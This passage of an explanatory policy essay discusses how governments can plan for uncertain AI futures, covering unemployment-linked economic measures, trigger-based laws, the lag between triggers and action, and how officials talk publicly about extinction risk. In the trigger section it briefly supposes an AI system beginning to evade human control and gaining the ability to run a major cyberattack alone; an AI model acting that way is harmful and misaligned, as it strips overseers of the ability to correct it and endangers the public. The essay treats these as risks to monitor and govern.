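| Fast: possibly dramatic job losses and rising inequality | Public investment funds with stakes in AI; value-added taxes; a low tax on business wealth |

The support for displaced workers would start at about $700 million a year and grow or shrink with the number of jobs lost, so its designers would not have to predict that number correctly.

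Anthropic says the ideas are not necessarily its own positions, but it has long campaigned for faster permits, which would help it build data centers. "Nearly all scenarios" refers only to economic ones. Someone who fears losing control of AI would not want to speed up building the data centers that train it, so faster permits are a poor example of a policy that suits every future.

In June 2026, Anthropic published its own framework, which uses the unemployment rate as the main sign of which scenario has arrived (Anthropic, 2026). At about 5%, the government would prepare, for instance by giving more Americans investment accounts. At about 10%, it would extend unemployment benefits and might slow the pace at which companies replace workers. If unemployment exceeded its historical peaks, the government would need new taxes and ways of sharing income, which Anthropic lists but is not yet ready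 to recommend.

The framework also shows why officials can't wait to see which scenario arrives. Investment accounts take years to grow, so they have to start before the disruption that would make them necessary. Some early measures could do harm later by tying incomes more closely to having a job when there might not be enough jobs.

### Commitments with triggers

A trigger is a condition, set in advance, that brings a policy into force. For example, a law might require companies to get government approval to release new models once independent testers have shown that AI can carry out a major cyberattack alone. A legislator who puts the chance of this at 2% and one who puts it at 60% could both vote for the law, because the first expects the restriction never to apply and the second wants it in place if AI gains this ability.

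The trigger has to match the danger. Unemployment is easy to measure, but it would not rise because an AI system had begun to evade human control. To detect that, governments need tests of what AI can do. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor describe plans to turn their system for testing AI agents into an early warning of when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* includes a companion proposal for governing increasingly capable systems, with measures ranging from transparency and independent evaluation to government power to block dangerous deployments.

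Policies that wait for a trigger can start too late. America has had a programme to extend unemployment benefits automatically since 1970, but Anthropic notes that it often starts late and unevenly, so Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. AI leaves less time than a recession does. Suppose the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, and a new regulator needs 18 months to start work after the trigger. By then AI could complete tasks about 23 times as long as when the trigger was met. Legislators would need to set the threshold far below the level they fear, or create the regulator beforehand and have the trigger activate only its powers.

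An early threshold will also cause false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor regard capabilities as necessary for large effects but not always sufficient, so an AI system could cross the threshold years before anyone used it in a way that had such effects. A restriction would then be a burden with no benefit. The best early triggers therefore lead to reversible steps that impose little burden, such as more frequent inspections, with bans reserved for when there is stronger evidence.

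Companies may also use their most capable models internally before anyone outside has tested them. A trigger that applies only on release would miss this internal use, which is one practical reason for the disclosure rules both camps support.

In September 2026 Anthropic's economists described several paths for the American economy and said that it could become clear within the next year or two which one was under way, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Their model leaves out financial disruption, policy responses and possible catastrophic risks, as Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out. The model could help a finance ministry choose between economic policies, but because of these omissions a reassuring result would not mean that AI was under control.

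### What to plan for and what to say

Deciding which scenarios to plan for is separate from deciding which to discuss in public. A plan should improve the outcome in the futures that matter. A public statement should be true and help people understand the issue, and many organizations also want it to win support. An official could reasonably spend a tenth of a budget on loss of control and never mention it in a speech, just as governments prepare for many emergencies that ministers seldom discuss. A campaigner could talk mostly about jobs because voters care about them, while supporting rules that would also restrain a superintelligence.

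Planning for one scenario while emphasizing another in public has drawbacks. Officials who plan for extreme outcomes in private avoid alarming people, but they also avoid scrutiny, and the public can't object to emergency powers it doesn't know about. Campaigners who talk about jobs but worry mainly about extinction may win more support, but lose trust if voters discover their main concern.

Saying plainly that extinction is possible may also be worthwhile, even if it persuades few people. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, a LessWrong post, argues for a short sentence in everyday language telling people how many experts think AI poses a significant risk of extinction. If those experts keep quiet, the public may assume they are not worried. This is a good reason for experts to state their beliefs, but it doesn't establish how much a government should spend on the risk.

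A statement can also call for action without saying which action. In July 2026 hundreds of economists and technology leaders signed the MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now*, which urged policymakers to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI towards helping people. The economics writer Noah Smith refused to sign, explaining in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)* that he could find no actual policy in it and feared people would later associate him with whatever policies its authors proposed. *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* objected to the forecast that AI would transform the economy in years instead of decades, and asked why the statement mentioned job losses before higher living standards.

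As with the 2023 extinction statement, the vague wording probably helped attract signatures, but it left officials to work out which scenario to prepare for and how.

People may mistake a detailed plan for a prediction. Kokotajlo's team had labelled its 2040 plan a recommendation, but Rodriguez and Cox (2026) still began their summary of an interview with him by explaining that the plan was not a prediction. Governments that publish contingency plans for AI will face the same misunderstanding. They can reduce it by stating beside each plan roughly how likely they think the scenario is and what evidence would make them act.
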